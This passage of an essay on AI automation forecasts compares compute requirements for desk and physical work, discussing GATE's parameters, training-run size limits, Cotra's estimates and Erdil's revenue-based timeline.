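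These prices are probably too low. GATE's ceiling for hardware assumes arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, which store very little detail, and the same appendix puts the energy efficiency of 16-bit arithmetic about seventeen times lower. With 16-bit arithmetic, a premium of 3 costs around $50 trillion. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, the hundred-thousandfold gain needed to reach the ceiling will take until the 2050s, so the $3 billion price for a run would not apply before then.

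*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a study of the energy and materials that computation uses, has three scenarios for the largest training run in 2035: about 10^31.4, 10^32.1 and 10^35.5 FLOP. With algorithms at GATE's ceiling, only the highest reaches T, and it is also just large enough for a premium of 3. The middle one misses T by less than half an order of magnitude. The scenarios therefore range from no full automation in 2035 to robots that can do a task a thousand times more demanding than T.

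*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) explains why a training run can also be too large to finish, whatever the budget. A network learns from its data in batches and has to update its parameters after each batch before it starts the next. Within a batch, each layer needs the previous layer's output. More chips can share the work inside a layer, but the batches and layers must still run in sequence, and as each chip's share gets smaller, the chips spend more of their time passing data to one another.

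In a theoretical model of a three-month training run with 2024 technology, chips start to lose useful working time at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Specialised high-speed links between chips raise that threshold to about 10³⁰. At about 10³¹, signal delays make a larger run impossible. Better links might allow runs up to two orders of magnitude larger, but going further would need bigger batches or networks with fewer, wider layers, which may be quite difficult. These limits have not been tested because that would take millions of chips.

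At fivefold growth a year, the largest run reaches 10²⁸ physical FLOP in 2028 and 10³¹ in 2032. Multiplying 10³¹ by GATE's ceiling for algorithms gives 10³⁵ effective FLOP, one and a half orders of magnitude short of T. GATE allows extra running compute to replace up to two and a half orders of magnitude of training compute, which puts T within reach, but not a premium of three orders of magnitude above T. If better links add the full two orders of magnitude, the premium is only just within reach, and only for a robot that has time to use all the extra running compute.

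These limits make the placement of the premium matter even more. Taking it out of T puts the requirement for desk work at 10^33.5, well under the 2024 limit, and leaves robots as a borderline case. A modeller who instead adds it on top of T may be unintentionally predicting that physical work is never fully automated.

### Recalibrating T

The dates depend most on T, which comes from Cotra's 2020 estimate and is uncertain by more than a premium of 3. GATE allows values of T from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. At 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, full automation arrives between 2031 and 2038 across that range. With the slowdown in 2030, it arrives between 2034 and 2061. Converting Cotra's figure from 2020 algorithms to 2025 ones alone lowers T by about two orders of magnitude, which moves the date with the slowdown from 2046 to 2039.

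Six years of progress since Cotra's report should help narrow this down, at least for cognitive work. Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knows of, used physical compute ten orders of magnitude below GATE's T, and better algorithms close only a small part of the gap. On trend, the effective compute of the largest run is about 10^27.5 in mid-2026 and reaches 10^30.6, where GATE's automated share starts to rise, in early 2029.

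That long wait looks even less plausible now than it did in 2025. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. Globaia, which summarises the assessment, calls the result a subjective estimate for a single laboratory and says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The size of the effect is therefore open to doubt, but a model in which AI has gained no new economic ability since early 2025 looks wrong for desk work.

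If the share of desk work that AI can do began to rise in mid-2026, at 10^27.5 FLOP, the requirement for *all* desk work depends on the FLOP gap. The last column shows the premium for physical work if it still needs 10^36.5 FLOP.

| FLOP gap for cognitive tasks | Requirement for all cognitive tasks | Date at 1.18 a year | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 (GATE's default) | 10^33.4 | 2031 | 3.1 |
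| 4 (Davidson's best guess) | 10^31.5 | 2029 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10^29.5 | 2028 | 7.0 |

The physical premium grows as AI gets better at desk work on little compute, but this is weak evidence for Moravec's paradox because the calculation keeps the physical requirement at 10^36.5. That figure is large mainly because of the long horizons in Cotra's estimate, not because of physical tasks. If the systems of 2026 show that lawyers' and programmers' work doesn't require such long horizons, there is also less reason to expect plumbing to require them. If both requirements are lowered by the same amount, m is zero and the date of full automation in the last row is 2028 instead of 2034.

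Progress in cognitive work is good evidence about the compute that cognitive tasks require, but it provides little evidence about m. Only evidence from robots can establish the requirement for physical tasks, and the robot scaling studies give, at best, the compute needed for pushing and grasping.

A modeller could also lower the cognitive requirement too far, because an AI that gives impressive answers can't necessarily automate a job. Erdil observes that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work. In April 2025 he estimated that AI brought in roughly $10,000 a year for each H100's worth of computing power, about the same as world output per person, and that this figure hadn't grown since ChatGPT appeared, even though models had become much more capable. GATE sets its starting share of automated tasks partly from the share of world output spent on computing, so a modeller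 could update it from spending data. Those data would reflect progress more slowly than benchmarks do, but they would be more relevant to automation.

### Forecasts that separate desk work from physical work

In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, or 2045, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. He bases this on when AI revenue could reach the roughly $20 trillion a year that he estimates the world's remote work earns, not on a training requirement. Extending Nvidia's revenue growth at a constant percentage rate gives seven or eight years, while extending it as a straight line gives centuries. He assumes growth between these two, slowing by about 30% with each doubling, partly because internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew much more slowly.

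He checks this against the compute available to run AI. On current price trends, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP/s in 20 years, ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. He considers that a natural point for AI work to overtake human work in importance, because he expects AI's advantage over people to shrink as tasks get closer to what brains evolved to do. He says computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the multi-step research that AI agents do. If the pattern continues into physical work, the first capable robots could be slower than people and cost more.

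Erdil gives no date for automating physical work in that essay, but his reasoning suggests that it could come soon after remote work is automated, even if that happens late. He expects growth to accelerate once AI has automated much of the economy. If fully automating remote work sets off that acceleration, even a large premium might take only a few years to overcome.

Bara's worked example has the opposite pattern, with 80 years between the two, but that gap depends on his error in converting units.

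Cotra expects much shorter waits. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Overcoming a premium of 3 orders of magnitude in that time would require effective compute to grow by 1.5 to 3 orders of magnitude a year, which is faster than the recent trend but not absurdly so. The article calls for closer thought about what building such technologies would take. This constraint is separate from training the systems that design them, since building a better robot from a finished design takes a factory rather than a larger training run.

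In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate "self-sufficient AI", which Cotra defines as AI with enough mines, factories and robots to need no cognitive or physical help from people. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. Their milestone is more demanding than full automation in GATE because the machines must exist, not merely be trainable. Much of the debate is about humanoid robots' shortcomings, companies' incentives, and knowledge that workers have never written down. If Lee is right about those, no choice of g would bring the date closer.
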